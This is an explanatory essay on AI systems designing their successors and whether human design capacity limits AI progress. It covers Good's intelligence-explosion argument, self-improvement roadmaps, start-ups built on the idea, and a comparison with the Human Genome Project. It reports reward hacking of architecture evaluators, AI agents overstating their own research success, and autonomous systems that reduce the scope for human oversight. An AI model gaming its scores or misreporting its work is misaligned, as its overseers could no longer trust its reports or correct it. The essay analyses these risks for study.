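# Machines as designers of the next AI systems, and whether human design capacity is the bottleneck

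## What it means for a machine to design its successor

A successor system is an AI system designed wholly or largely by another AI system. For most of AI's history, human researchers made nearly all the design choices, and computers ran the calculations those choices required. Some researchers now propose that AI systems should take over the design choices too, by inventing the ideas behind the next systems and picking which ones to keep.

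The main argument for having machines design AI systems is speed. A team of people can produce, judge and combine only so many ideas in a year. If that rate, the team's human design capacity, is what limits progress, then machines that supply ideas faster would speed it up. If something else is scarcer, such as processing power for experiments, more ideas would help much less. Most of the disagreement is over which input is the scarcest, and therefore the bottleneck.

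### What a designer decides

Most modern AI systems are built around a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights, and a training program sets them rather than a person. The program feeds the network an example, computes how wrong the output was, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

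The designer works one level up, on the things the training program takes as given:

- the architecture, meaning the plan of the network: which computations it performs and how they connect
- the learning rule, which turns an error into a change of weights
- the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the error in predicting the next word
- the data, including how much of each kind and in what order
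- the training code, which runs all this across thousands of chips
- the surrounding tools, or "harness": the instructions, memory and outside programs that a trained model works with

A proposed change to any of the items that shape how a system works or learns is an algorithmic idea.

Designing a neural network means choosing its plan and the procedure for training it. Software then sets the weights within those choices, so in one sense machines have always made neural networks. The line between design and training is sometimes blurry. When a lab has one model write training text for the next, the older model supplies part of the data, but people still decide whether to use such text, how much of it to use, and for what purpose.

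### One cycle of research

A small example comes from how language models use earlier text. A model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, drawing on the earlier words for each new one. In the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, parallel units called attention heads retrieve information from those earlier words. Each head stores two lists of numbers for every earlier word: a "key", used to work out how relevant that word is now, and a "value", the information to pass on if it is relevant.

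The storage adds up. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads in each layer and 128 numbers in each list keeps 32 × 32 × 2 × 128 = 262,144 numbers per word. At two bytes a number that is about half a megabyte, so a text of 100,000 words takes up some 52 gigabytes. Now somebody has an idea: let every four heads share one key and one value. Storage falls to a quarter, about 13 gigabytes. The worry is that heads which share their notes may predict worse. (Google researchers did publish this idea, in 2023, as "grouped-query attention", and many models now use it.)

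From there the work goes roughly like this.

| Step | In the example | What it mostly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest that heads share keys and values | Human judgement |
| Implement | Rewrite the attention code and fix the bugs | Skilled work, much of it now by AI |
| Train a small version | Train small models with different amounts of sharing, plus one with none | Compute |
| Measure | Record memory use, speed and prediction error | Compute, plus judgement about what to measure |
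| Select | Decide whether the saving is worth the lost accuracy | Human judgement |
| Scale up | Train the full-size model with the change | A great deal of compute, and the judgement to commit it |

Compute here means the processing power available for training models and running experiments. Testing an idea on a small model first saves compute, but an idea that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, so the final step of trying it on a large model is always somewhat uncertain.

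In this cycle, generation means producing candidate ideas, and selection means deciding which ones to test, keep and build on. Selection happens both before and after an experiment. After the experiment, it can use an evaluator, which is the test, program or judge that scores a candidate. Before the experiment there is no score, so researchers rely on what they call research taste, the ability to predict which ideas are worth testing.

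Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas and enough compute for 100 small trials. If a machine raises the number of ideas to 10,000, the lab can still run only 100 trials. It gains only if the new ideas are better on average, or if a person or machine can tell which 100 of the 10,000 deserve a trial. A lab with 50 ideas and the same compute does need more ideas, because it can run more trials than it has ideas to test.

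Researchers can also quantify the value of a good idea. The memory example helps mainly when people use the finished model. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes an explanation that uses the term "compute multiplier" for ideas that reduce the compute needed for training. A 4x multiplier lets a lab train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would otherwise have needed 400. Multipliers stack, at least when the ideas behind them do not interfere with one another, so a 1.5x idea followed by a 2x idea can give a combined multiplier of about 3x.

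AI has largely taken over the implementation step of this cycle, while people still make the choices before and after it. In the summer of 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, AI writes more than 80 percent of the company's code. Yang, an expert cited by the magazine, nonetheless declined to call this genuine recursive self-improvement. People still chose which part of the code the AI should improve, and they had to check its work because it too often invented something that did not work.

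### Good's argument

The idea that the whole cycle could pass to machines is older than any of the technology above. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in a few lines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
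2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

From this he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, in a passage Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people need ever make. This line is often quoted without its proviso, which a later book available on the e-book service Bookmate includes: the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

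The first premise is a definition, so it cannot be false, but it does not show that such a machine is possible or how to build one. Good thought that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Engineers have since made a lot of progress with rather little of that understanding, by training larger networks on more data.

The second premise is incomplete because only part of designing an AI system is intellectual activity. The "propose" and "select" steps are intellectual, but training the small version takes chips, electricity and time, however good the designer is. A better designer might need fewer experiments, but how many fewer is a factual question that can't be answered from the definition.

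If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build, a designer that far surpasses people should be able to build a better one with the same resources. That supports only one round of improvement. An intelligence explosion needs many rounds, and the gains must not shrink too quickly from one to the next. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) gives an example of repeated self-improvement that doesn't lead to an explosion. A compiler is a program that turns code written by people into code a computer can run. An optimizing compiler can process its own source code to produce a faster version of itself. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero.

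Good also set a stricter condition than his argument needed. To start the process he described, a machine would only have to surpass people at designing AI systems, not at poetry or diplomacy, and this narrower version is the one now in dispute. Oddly, the proposals would give machines the imaginative work, although Good thought that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and that "man has the advantage in imagination".

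### Recursive self-improvement, and the degrees short of it

The modern name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement: a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved ones are better at making further improvements. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which designs and creates a better one again, and so on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with pinning down the key condition in the 2000s. What has to grow is the capacity to improve, and better performance at ordinary tasks does not count. (The same history gives the strictest version as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial.)

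Salvaggio asks what exactly "self" refers to in AI self-improvement. The question is fair, since in most of the scenarios under discussion one system helps to make another, and no single program rewrites itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, with no philosophical implications. It also allows for routes other than redesign. AI systems might improve through the data they produce, or by dividing labour among many specialized copies. Here, "successor system" means one produced by redesign, through code and blueprints.

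Definitions differ on how much a system must do to count as designing its successor. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modification, and uses the revised version for further work and further improvement. The revised version need not be better at making improvements, though that is the hope. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in virtual and physical worlds, requires that the change reach the improvement process itself, and that the changed process produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old one would. Few of the systems it reviews make a recursive update at all by that standard. The stricter definition is better for judging the bottleneck argument, because an AI agent can find a cheaper way to train models without speeding up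 the research process that found it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also draws this distinction.

Between a coding assistant and Good's machine lies a lot of ground. The best-known attempt to divide it up is "The Last AI Built by Humans", which 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published in September 2026. Part of the motive is money: according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers see self-improvement as a way to deal with the rising cost of developing advanced models. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes their five levels:

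- Level 1: the AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- Level 2: the AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
- Level 3: the AI decides what the model learns next.
- Level 4: the AI decides how the model adapts after release.
- Level 5: the AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

In the memory example, a Level 1 system writes the code for shared keys and values because a researcher asked for it. A Level 2 system identifies memory as the problem and picks a remedy. At Level 5, the AI might change how the lab finds and tests such remedies. Jeff Clune's "AI-generating algorithms" aim at the upper end of this range. In his proposal, a search process would invent architectures, learning rules and training tasks together.

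Level numbers are not comparable across papers. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) reserves Level 3 of its scale, recursive self-improvement, for systems whose updating procedure is itself revised. An agent that improves steadily under a fixed updating procedure stays at Level 2.

Even at Level 5 of the five-level roadmap, people can set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases, as The Rundown AI points out. A single number doesn't show which of these roles people keep. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses a measure that follows the research cycle more closely. Its measure, "loop closure", is higher the more of the cycle a system runs without outside help, from setting its own tasks and gathering feedback to devising, choosing and adopting updates. A lab could fully automate the proposal of updates while people still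 decide whether to commit each one.

The roadmap also sorts 491 existing papers by level. It places about 370 (75.4%) at Levels 1 and 2 and about 29 (5.9%) at Level 5, which leaves roughly 92 at Levels 3 and 4.

If the papers were sorted correctly, these figures are a fair guide to where published research effort has gone, but not to what machines can do. The count gives each paper the same weight, although one strong Level 5 system would matter more than 300 weak ones at Level 1. Companies also have good commercial reasons not to publish their best methods. And a paper's level depends on what the system can change, not on whether the changes help. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem.

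Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how often researchers properly test the stronger claim, that the "improver" (the procedure that proposes changes) has itself got better. They read 114 studies of self-improving systems in full, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. A proper test gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what each produces. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison, usually a favourable one, but only 4 ran this test. In the other 22, the later improver may well have been better, but it may also have had a better starting system or more compute.

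## The proposals and the argument that human designers are the limit

Several of the ideas behind today's proposals already appear in *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper by Jeff Clune, then a researcher at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming. Clune starts from what he calls the "manual AI approach" to building general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as people). He thought most machine learning researchers were following this approach without saying so. In Phase One, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, usually one per paper. In Phase Two, somebody combines them all into one machine.

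Clune lists nearly 60 candidate building blocks, including attention, memory, planning and "theory of mind" (a grasp of what others think), and calls the list very partial. Researchers would still have to find the right variant of each.

Phase Two seemed even harder to Clune. With only 30 blocks, and no choice except whether to include each one, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible machines. If each block added a fixed amount of performance, about 30 tests would identify the useful ones. But blocks interact, so a version that works well with some components can fail with others. When the assembled machine fails, someone has to find the fault among dozens or hundreds of parts, many of them neural networks that are hard to interpret. The successful attempts Clune knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks and could not establish what each one contributed. He also doubted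 that small teams publishing a few papers a year could do the job, which might take something like the Apollo program.

Clune argues that human design capacity is the limit, but mostly when it comes to combining ideas, which he doubted people could manage. Researchers were producing plenty of ideas.

### Learning the design instead

Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It has three "pillars":

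- Learned architectures: a search program varies the plan of the network, trains the candidates and builds on the better ones.
- Learned learning algorithms: an outer process picks a rule for adjusting weights, lets a network train with it, records how well the network learned, and then changes the rule.
- Generated environments: the system invents the tasks and virtual worlds in which its networks learn. Clune considers this the hardest pillar, and in 2019 almost nobody had worked on it.

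This takes a lot of compute because each step of the outer process needs at least one training run. If a run takes an hour, trying 10,000 learning rules takes at least 10,000 hours. Clune expected AI-GAs to need "extraordinary amounts of computation" by the standards of the time. He also saw an advantage in this, since a simple search can readily use more compute as it becomes available. People might still have to choose some of the components, such as the kinds of artificial neuron the search can use.

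Clune's main evidence is that learned solutions have repeatedly displaced hand-designed ones in the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and compute to train the entire system, and the learned systems worked better. Clune expected the same to happen to the architectures and algorithms used for learning. He pointed out that architectures found by automated search had already set records on two image-recognition benchmarks.

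The vision example is weaker evidence than it seems that machines can take over the designer's job. The systems of 2012 learned their own detectors, but people had designed the networks that learned them, and people also designed the transformer. Only the architecture-search records bear directly on the question, and they came from image classification, where an automatic test can score every candidate.

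Clune's other argument is that evolution, an unintelligent process, eventually produced the human mind given the right conditions. This shows that such a search can succeed, but not that people have enough computing power to carry one out. Clune says that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open how to get a similar result with far less.

He thinks AI-GAs are somewhat more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty", and he recommends shifting a substantial share of research effort to them without abandoning the manual path. Each path would still be worth following if the other succeeded. For instance, people probably would not understand a mind made by a machine, and building one by hand could help them understand it.

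### From evolution to language models

Clune's search programs resembled evolution. Language models made a different kind of search possible because they can read about earlier designs and write new ones directly as code. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, ASI-Arch, in which AI agents propose architectures, write the code, train the resulting models and use the results to guide the next proposal. ASI-Arch can create architectures outside the set of options that people laid out in advance, which earlier architecture searches could not do.

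The first version of the paper, from July 2025, claimed that human cognitive capacity limits the pace of AI research. The current version has a new title and makes a more modest claim, that exploring architectures by hand is slow and expensive and typically takes months of expert effort for each leading design. Hiring more experts may not help much if human cognition is the limit, but it would help if the problem is the amount of expert effort required. In that case, the argument for using machines is mainly that they are cheaper and easier to multiply than experts.

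### Two companies founded on the idea

In August 2026 four senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, founded Discovery Loop. Google is both an investor and the company's cloud provider, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

On its website, Discovery Loop says scientific discovery is "bottlenecked" because researchers propose an experiment, run it, examine the results and try again, largely by hand and one round at a time. The company wants to automate the whole loop and run thousands of experiments in parallel. It believes this can work for any loop "with measurable outcomes". That condition excludes problems for which nobody has a good evaluator.

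The company plans to start with machine learning and use the results on its own technology before moving on to other sciences. In a launch thread that his investor Jacobs republished, Dean says that being its own first customer will give the company rapid feedback. Using its own results also makes the plan potentially recursive, because a better model could run the next round of experiments on models.

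The founders acknowledge a gap in their plan. Vinyals told Wired that the company would focus on how models come up with new ideas to try, and added that this is "not something that currently they're super strong at" (quoted in The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*). Liu (2026), in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, paraphrases Le as saying the same. Liu adds that people and AI will propose ideas together at first, and that the long-term aim is more automation. Le was hopeful, telling Wired that the company might discover "a different transformer architecture".

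Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that by December the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion, and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He adds that it is "at least 10x as productive per person" as what the team has seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he does not name. The loop count is also hard to interpret, because a loop might produce a better training method, slightly faster code, or nothing.

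Recursive, led by Richard Socher, aims for fuller automation from the start. In an interview published as *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher says that asking an AI to make something else better is "just improvement". Recursive wants to automate the whole process of ideation, implementation and validation, first for AI research and eventually for research of any kind.

The company's launch statement promised "open-ended algorithms". Der Spiegel explains that such an algorithm learns from each problem it solves and then looks for a harder one, whereas an ordinary algorithm stops after solving the problem it was given. This is close to the third pillar described by Clune, who is a co-founder of Recursive according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, the company's lead investor. GV also repeats the argument from evolution, observing that the human brain runs on only 20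 watts, but that figure is the power needed to run a brain and doesn't measure the resources used in the evolutionary search that produced it.

Another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, borrows the idea of an "information barrier" from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* describes it as the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb and connect. Two months after the launch, Recursive signed a $410 million multi-year deal for cloud computing. In Amazon's announcement, Socher says Recursive's system can already "outperform years of human optimization". Optimization usually means raising a score that people have chosen, so even if he is right, the system may not be able to decide which problem is worth the effort.

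### The argument, step by step

These researchers and companies each make part of the bottleneck argument. The whole of it needs something like the following:

1. Progress in AI depends on the supply of tested algorithmic ideas.
2. Human designers limit that supply.
3. Machines can generate and select ideas as well as people can, or so cheaply that it makes up for being worse.
4. Once machines do this, no other input becomes the bottleneck.

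If all four premises hold, giving machines the design work would make progress much faster. Four rival explanations contradict different premises, and in each the scarce resource is something other than human designers.

| Rival explanation | What is scarce | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good examples and tasks to learn from | 1, because a new method may achieve little without new data |
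| Coordination | Teams that can focus and combine their work | 2, because the same people could supply more if they worked together differently |
| Testing | Quick, trustworthy measurements of whether an idea works | 3, because machines cannot select well without a good evaluator; also 4, if tests stay slow |
| Compute | Processing power for experiments and full-size training | 2, if labs already have more ideas than they can try; otherwise 4 |

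Premise 1 is roughly right but incomplete. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, recall that from the 2010s researchers got large gains by training ever-larger models, while the architecture, data and objective stayed mostly fixed. When methods did change, data often changed with them. AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. More recently, training models to reason in steps needed problems with checkable answers.

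A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that collecting such data was itself an idea, which a machine could have had. A machine might also write many of the problems, as in Clune's third pillar. But an idea about data leads to progress only once the data exist, and somebody still had to label the photographs.

Premise 2 covers several complaints. The first ASI-Arch paper attributes the bottleneck to the limits of human thinking, Discovery Loop to manual experiments, and Rocktäschel to the volume of knowledge that people have to absorb. AI coding tools have taken over much of the implementation work, so they should already have partly relieved the bottleneck if manual experiments are the main cause, and should have helped less if the cause is human thinking.

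A lab can test premise 2 by checking whether its chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try. The premise holds only where they do, and this can differ between labs and between projects in the same lab.

Supporters of the argument that human designers are the limit draw opposite lessons from coordination. Clune thought that combining the building blocks might take an extremely large team on one project, while Dean prefers small teams. In a conversation at Stanford, Dean argued that cloud computing now gives small companies world-class compute, and that small teams can concentrate on one goal without the coordination costs of a big organization, according to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026). If he is right, some of Discovery Loop's tenfold productivity may come from being small. Unusually good staff or more compute per person may also explain some of it. To show what automation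 adds, the company would have to compare similar teams with and without it.

### Can machines do it as well, or cheaply enough?

Premise 3 allows two ways for machines to succeed, and whether the cheap way works depends on the cost of testing an idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of a researcher's ideas works and each costs $5,000 in salary, while one in 200 of a machine's ideas works and each costs $5. If a test costs $10, finding one idea that works costs about $50,000 with the researcher and $3,000 with the machine. If a test costs $10,000, it costs $150,000 with the researcher and about $2 million with the machine. Cheap ideas that rarely work therefore save money only when tests are also cheap, or when something can filter out most of the bad ideas before testing.

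AI research has both kinds of test. Timing a piece of code takes seconds, but Xu and colleagues say that measuring an architecture's quality requires training a model from scratch and running benchmarks. They call this process costly, indirect and "vulnerable to reward hacking", meaning that a candidate can get a high score without being a better design. A machine that generates ideas quickly will soon find candidates that do this.

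Most evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI models do not yet match human researchers outright. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave frontier models a research problem that people had recently answered well with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In this training technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The frontier models had never seen the paper describing it. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique gives.

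This test is demanding and perhaps slightly unfair, because the researcher's technique was a published success and nobody counts the human attempts that failed. A fairer comparison would give a group of researchers the same problem and budget. The test also covers only one technique. Still, the result fits what Vinyals said about new ideas, and he has strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", points to another problem for any lab that lets its agents report on their own success.

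According to Liu, Dean expects future models to have near doctoral-level knowledge of many fields at once. That breadth is hard for a person to match, and it could help models find connections that specialists miss. This would directly answer Rocktäschel's worry about the information barrier. But knowing many fields is different from having research taste, and premise 3 requires both, or a substitute for taste that uses very few resources.

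### What happens when ideas are plentiful

Premise 4 is the weakest of the four as it stands, and some supporters of machine-led design come close to rejecting it. "The only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power," Jürgen Schmidhuber told Der Spiegel. The compute explanation is about the second of those limits. Recursive's cloud deal is worth about 63% of the $650 million the company launched with, so it evidently expects to need a lot of computing power as well as ideas.

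ASI-Arch's agents could keep proposing designs for as long as hardware was available. Over 1,773 experiments, the number of successful architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues present this as good news because more compute reliably produced more discoveries. It also means that twice as many discoveries took about twice as much compute, so the pace of discovery depended on compute rather than on the supply of ideas.

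The argument can still work with a weaker version of premise 4, in which other inputs may eventually become scarce, but only after progress has become much faster. The size of the speedup depends on how much of a project's time goes to human design. If a project takes four months of human design work and six months of training runs, instant design shortens it only from ten months to six.

Machines could also shorten the six months. A better designer might need fewer runs, or find compute multipliers that let the lab run more experiments on the same chips. This is probably the best reply to the compute explanation, but it works only if machines keep finding such savings and the savings carry over from small models to large ones.

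### The rival proposal: improve people and machines together

Weston and Foerster, both at Meta's research lab FAIR when their paper appeared in December 2025, think autonomous self-improvement is the wrong goal. They propose "co-improvement", which means building AI systems specifically to do AI research with people. People and AI systems would choose problems, build benchmarks, design experiments and analyse errors together, and both would get better at research as a result. Foerster had earlier worked with Clune on *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 attempt to automate research from end to end.

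They give several reasons why joint research would be faster. People and AI systems are currently good at different things, and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. Models also tend to gain the skills that developers target, as happened with coding, and developers have put far less effort into making them good research partners. Past breakthroughs took many intermediate results and dead ends, so making researchers better at their work should bring the next one sooner.

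Weston and Foerster argue that joint work is safer because people who take part in every cycle can steer it. It would also be more transparent, and people would understand more of what they were building. An autonomous system might instead pursue a faulty version of its goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores human needs. They quote a concession from an essay in favour of AI learning from its own experience: such learning "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". They still expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, but they want to change how people get there.

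Weston and Foerster's claim about safety is more durable than their claim about speed. They offer no experiment that compares joint research with autonomous research, and their case for speed depends on people being better at some of the work. They expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions", and when that happens, keeping people involved may start to slow research down.

Supporters of full automation will probably argue that every human check brings back the old bottleneck. Whether it does depends on the number of loops. If a person spent an hour reviewing each of Discovery Loop's 5,000 loops, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, and 43 people working full time for three months have about 22,000. With 50,000 loops, they would not have enough time and would have to review a sample or rely on other machines. For now the two camps may not differ much in practice, since Discovery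 Loop also plans to have people and AI propose ideas together at first.

Recursive's founders have responded to safety concerns quite differently. Socher dismisses the catastrophe scenarios as "very creative sci-fi" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, takes the danger seriously. He believes that somebody will invent self-improving AI in any case and that its benefits will probably outweigh the risks, so he would rather help make it go well. His argument gives a careful researcher a reason to join the work but doesn't settle how much of it to automate, so someone who accepts all of it could still choose co-improvement.

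## The comparison with the Human Genome Project and other large projects

Other fields have also faced more work than people could do by hand. The best-known case in biology is the Human Genome Project, where automation helped to cut an estimated century of work to about fifteen years. The project could be cited as a precedent for handing AI research to machines, but people who compare AI with it are usually arguing for something else.

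### What the genome project did

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, a chain of chemical units that biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion letters, and the main goal of the Human Genome Project was to find their order.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and ended in April 2003, more than two years early. Its leaders had told the US Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side with the Department of Energy, gave the final figure as $2.7 billion in its announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). Another commonly quoted figure, $3.8 billion, matches the sum of the yearly US budgets that Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists for 1988 to 2003, so much of the gap is probably inflation. More than half of the $3.8 billion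 came in the last five years.

Twenty centres in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States did the sequencing, and five of them produced most of the data. NHGRI's later fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, explains that the work had to be concentrated in a modest number of large centres for economies of scale. In *Twenty-five years of big biology*, Green, Watson and Collins (2015), who had each directed NHGRI, count more than 2,000 researchers in all.

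The centres first sequenced segments of roughly 100,000 to 300,000 letters. Software then had to join thousands of these segments into a continuous sequence for each chromosome. Green and colleagues admit that the project planned for this step too late, and that a small group of specialists rescued it within months.

The leaders also defined a "finished" sequence as one with fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and with gaps only where the technology of the day could not read the DNA reliably. The draft of June 2000 had more than 150,000 gaps, and the 2003 version had fewer than 400.

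When scientists proposed the Human Genome Project in the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that he would have been about right if the technology had stayed at its 1985 level. The project kept the same basic chemistry throughout but made it far faster, most importantly with automated sequencing machines from Applied Biosystems. In 1998, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the project still needed a two- to threefold improvement to reach its goals.

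Many biologists opposed the Human Genome Project. The geneticist David Botstein warned colleagues against "mindless big science", though he and David Baltimore soon came to support the project. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the country calling it "a waste of national resources". Critics feared that it would take money from individual researchers' grants. Some, including the cancer researcher Robert Weinberg, also expected to learn little from the sequence, because so little of the genome codes for proteins.

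The project's main groups adopted unusual data-sharing rules, the Bermuda Principles, in 1996, agreeing to put longer stretches of sequence into a public database within 24 hours of producing them. The project also had a private rival, Craig Venter's company Celera. The public centres mapped the genome and then sequenced it systematically, while Celera used a "shotgun" method, sequencing fragments and relying on software to reassemble them. *Notes from a Revolution* concludes that the competition produced the first reference genome sooner, and with more data, than either side could have managed alone. The two US agencies set aside 3 to 5 percent of their genome budgets to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the work.

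### Who compares AI with it, and why

Most people who apply the comparison to AI want public money or international cooperation. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) cites the genome project's $2.7 billion as a reason for the United States to invest heavily in AI. Lilian Coral, in an essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review, calls for an international effort to build an open, public language model, with rules for sharing like those agreed in Bermuda. She concedes that AI has no "neat endpoint".

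MICrONS was more directly concerned with where algorithmic ideas come from. In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, committed $100 million to the programme, which planned to map one cubic millimetre of rodent brain and use the findings to improve machine learning. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016) called it "similarly ambitious" to the Human Genome Project.

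The comparison with the Human Genome Project fits only half of the programme. In that half, three teams would record the activity and connections of about 100,000 neurons, which is slow, technical work on something that already exists. They would then have to work out what algorithms the neurons were running and turn those into usable code, which the researchers expected to be the hardest part. David Mumford, a mathematician who was not involved, praised the mapping but thought that transferring the results to artificial neural networks was "a little more far out".

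The gap between mapping something and understanding it also came up in a 2011 debate about AI. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that superhuman AI would arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software must come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought people were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 because it is so complicated, an obstacle he and Greaves called the "complexity brake". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

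Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to answer this kind of criticism, including the objection that hardware may grow exponentially while software stays "stuck in the mud".

Engineers have since made much progress on language models by Allen's third route, building systems from scratch. The complexity brake therefore matters less to AI than it seemed to in 2011. But the bird example is still a reason for caution about the genome comparison, because a complete list of DNA letters doesn't explain how a cell works either.

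No prominent advocate of machine-designed AI seems to have used the Human Genome Project to argue for it. Clune used a comparison with the Apollo program to argue against a big human project, warning that combining the building blocks by hand would probably occupy one very large team for "years or decades".

The Apollo comparison is also used to promote AI in science more generally. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory has compared the US government's Genesis Mission to Apollo in ambition and to the Manhattan Project in urgency. Genesis is meant to double scientific productivity in ten years, using AI agents that propose hypotheses and design experiments. Its subjects include energy, materials and biotechnology, so it is at most an indirect precedent for AI systems that design AI.

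### Spreading the search over volunteers' machines

The closest thing to a genome project for algorithmic ideas began with a much smaller experiment in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, set an AI agent to improve the training code of a small language model. He called the system "autoresearch". *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

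His next idea was to have many agents work on the problem at once. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, quotes him as wanting the work to be "massively collaborative" in the style of SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien civilizations. He said the goal was to emulate a research community instead of one PhD student.

Other people built versions of this within weeks. In one, autoresearch@home, which its makers describe on HN Showcase, volunteers lend their graphics chips (GPUs). An agent reads the best result so far, proposes a change, trains the model with it, and publishes the result, even when the change fails. If the change beats the record, every other agent starts from the new version.

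BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that the collective grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in its first four days. In that time, one agent produced 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested, more than twice the number of experiments run by all the agents combined. The article is a secondary account, and its figures for Karpathy's own run (276 experiments and 29 improvements) differ from Kahn's.

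That is a small but fairly direct piece of evidence on the bottleneck. In this project, the collective used up its tests long before it ran out of ideas to test, although many of the untested ideas may have been worthless.

### Where the likeness holds and where it breaks

A search over algorithmic ideas shares some of the features that made the Human Genome Project easy to organize on a large scale.

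| Feature | Genome project | Search over algorithmic ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Yes | Only a score that people choose |
| Independent pieces | Mostly, until assembly | Partly |
| Cheap check on each piece | Yes, once machines were fast | Yes for small models |
| Known end point | Roughly | No |
| Shared results | Yes, by rule | Yes in volunteer projects, rarely between companies |

The Human Genome Project's target was partly a choice, because the reference genome combined DNA from 20 anonymous people. But once the project had the DNA, the order of its letters was a fact, and no centre could succeed by reporting a different order. The nearest equivalent in AI research is a benchmark score, which a design can raise without being better in general.

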